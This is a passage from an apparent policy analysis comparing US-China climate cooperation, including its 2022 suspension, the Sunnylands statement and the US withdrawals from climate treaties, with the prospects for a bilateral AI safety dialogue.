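- the return of illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
- work against transnational crime
- work against illegal drugs
- climate talks

Both countries gain from all five kinds of civilian cooperation, which makes them similar to the topics recommended for a first round of AI talks. Beijing probably chose to stop them because Washington wanted them. American officials had long asked for help against fentanyl, which was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so stopping that help would hurt Biden more than Xi. A government can therefore gain leverage by withholding cooperation on a shared danger if the other government is known to worry about it more.

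The list did not include trade talks, which is mildly encouraging for the AI dialogue because the trade teams run it. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might spare talks that also protect its exports, but it could still drop the AI sessions and continue the trade talks.

### Sunnylands and the American withdrawals

Biden and Xi agreed to restart climate talks when they met in Bali in November 2022, but an alleged Chinese spy balloon over the United States disrupted relations again early the next year. The two countries' climate envoys, Kerry and Xie, met in Beijing in July 2023 and at Sunnylands in November. On 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, they published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023). In it, both countries promised to put the working group from 2021 into operation and said that their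 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas.

In *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, Li saw real progress in that promise because China had been vague about which gases its targets covered. But Li noted that, unlike in the Obama years, neither government made a groundbreaking commitment at home, and partly blamed the state of their relationship.

China kept part of the promise after the United States had left. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its economy-wide net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought the target was too small for the temperature goal in the Sunnylands statement.

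The American withdrawal took place in several steps:

- On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement.
- In July 2025 the State Department dismissed its last climate negotiators, as Nilsen and Paddison (2025), in *The US is sitting out the most consequential climate summit*, reported.
- On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered an exit from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests.
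- On 27 January 2026 the exit from Paris took effect, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.
- On 27 February 2027 the exit from the convention is due to take effect, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

The United States sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. A White House spokeswoman said the country was focused on "common sense, not climate nonsense", according to Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China* (2026) reported that China sent its vice president and several ministers. The day before the conference was due to end, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged in Shenzhen to supply more refined petroleum. Their declaration, which iG's *EUA, China e Rússia planejam ampliar produção de petróleo* (2026)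 prints in full, does not mention climate.

Official climate cooperation between the two countries has more or less stopped. There is no public sign that the working group has met since Trump returned to office. Stern expects any remaining cooperation to take place between states, provinces and cities or through Track II dialogues. About 120 people came to Antalya with a coalition of mostly Democratic American politicians and officials. They promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement, but they may have trouble convincing anyone that it would stay.

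### Could the two governments keep climate apart?

The United States and China kept their climate talks going through other disputes for long enough to reach agreements. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, his Chinese counterpart, kept negotiating in secret after China suspended the two countries' cyber working group in May 2014, and their presidents announced climate targets six months later. In September 2016, Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris Agreement together, less than two months after China had angrily rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

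The shared danger of climate change did not keep the climate talks open through the 2022 crisis over Taiwan, but a shared danger may help to restart talks after a crisis. The climate talks recovered sooner than some military contacts. Kerry was in Beijing 11 months after the suspension, while the maritime safety talks took 20 months to resume.

The suspension interrupted conversations more than policy. China went on building wind and solar power and published a plan to control methane in November 2023, as it had promised in Glasgow. The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, less than two months into the suspension. Rules for DNA suppliers or tests of new models might also survive a break in the AI dialogue, because each government can apply them by itself. An incident channel would not survive a break, because it works only if the other side answers.

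American domestic politics damaged climate cooperation far more than the rivalry with China did. Trump's White House said it was withdrawing from many international bodies partly because they "promote radical climate policies", according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. Trump's relations with Xi had little to do with the withdrawal and have since become friendlier. Kratsios's warning about "global governance" suggests that AI talks could meet similar objections in Washington even if China kept all its promises.

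### Did contested issues become easier after 2014?

Officials said at the time that climate work had improved the relationship. In *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change*, Obama and Xi (2015) called this work a "new pillar" of relations. After Paris, Stern said preparing the agreement had raised the relationship to "another new level", according to China Daily's *Paris deal took teamwork* (2015). If they were right, at least some contested issues should have become easier to settle.

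| Contested issue | What happened | Whether climate cooperation explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tariffs on information technology | The two sides broke a deadlock in November 2014; more than 50 economies completed the deal in December 2015 | Probably not, since the breakthrough came at the same summit as the climate targets |
| Military accidents | The defence ministries agreed rules for encounters between ships in November 2014 | Probably not, for the same reason |
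| Commercial hacking | Obama and Xi renounced it in September 2015 | Perhaps a little, but the threat of sanctions is a better explanation |
| An investment treaty | Negotiators had not finished when Obama left office in January 2017 | No improvement to explain |
| The South China Sea | China kept building up its artificial islands, and a US destroyer sailed past one in October 2015 | No improvement to explain |

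Headlines in China Daily's *China, US promise to reduce emissions* (2014) list the tariff and military agreements alongside the climate announcement. Officials had prepared all three for the same meeting, much as Soviet and American officials had saved smaller agreements for a summit in 1972. The climate announcement may have made the meeting a bigger success, but it did not come before the other two agreements.

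The climate negotiators got along well. Stern believes he met Xie more than a hundred times. They visited each other's home towns and went to a baseball game, and Stern credits their trust with helping them find terms that both sides could accept. But neither man had any authority over islands or investment, so their friendship could do little about the destroyer or the unfinished investment treaty. Trust between pathogen specialists may have just as little effect on the officials who license chips.

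There is better evidence that cooperation spread from one climate subject to another. The HFC agreement came first, the national targets followed 17 months later, and Paris came 13 months after that. According to the UN Environment Programme, its head called the HFC agreement a "confidence builder" at the time. Haas would have expected something like this, because the subjects were closely related and some of the same officials handled them. But both presidents wanted a climate agreement for their own reasons, and they might have reached one without starting with HFCs.

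We can't rule out that relations would have been worse after 2014 without the climate agreements. But in Li's account of Sunnylands, the influence ran the other way, with a bad relationship limiting what the climate envoys could achieve. In November 2026, Xi called relations under Trump "generally stable and improved", according to The Business Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin pledge to step up global supply*. That improvement came after official climate cooperation had collapsed, so the two countries evidently did not need such cooperation to improve relations.

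### How AI differs from climate change

The harm from greenhouse gases builds up over decades, so a few months without climate talks make almost no difference to the temperature. But a few days without contact could matter a great deal if an AI agent were spreading through another country's networks. Suspending AI talks would therefore be more dangerous than suspending climate talks was in 2022, which also gives both governments a stronger reason to avoid it. A sudden AI accident might also frighten them into an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into one in 1963, whereas warming seldom causes sudden alarm.

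Outsiders can also measure emissions fairly well. Lauri Myllyvirta's research group in Finland estimates China's every quarter, and UN scientists reported that American emissions had risen in 2025. By then, the Environmental Protection Agency had withheld American emissions data from the United Nations for the first time, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). Governments can make emissions harder to measure, but they cannot easily hide a country's coal consumption. By contrast, nobody outside an AI company can see whether it tested an unreleased model.

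National targets suited climate cooperation because every tonne that a country doesn't emit helps, whatever other countries do. Washington and Beijing could copy the method by each announcing which tests it will require of its developers, much as Sheehan proposes under "parallel action". But a terrorist can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so a strict American standard would give much less protection if China's were loose. The two governments would need to agree on at least a common minimum, which Obama and Xi never had to do for emissions.

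Climate technology also has less direct military value than AI. But commercial rivalry still caused trouble for climate cooperation. In May 2024, six months after the Sunnylands statement, Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% to protect American carmakers, although both governments had said they wanted electric cars to replace petrol ones.
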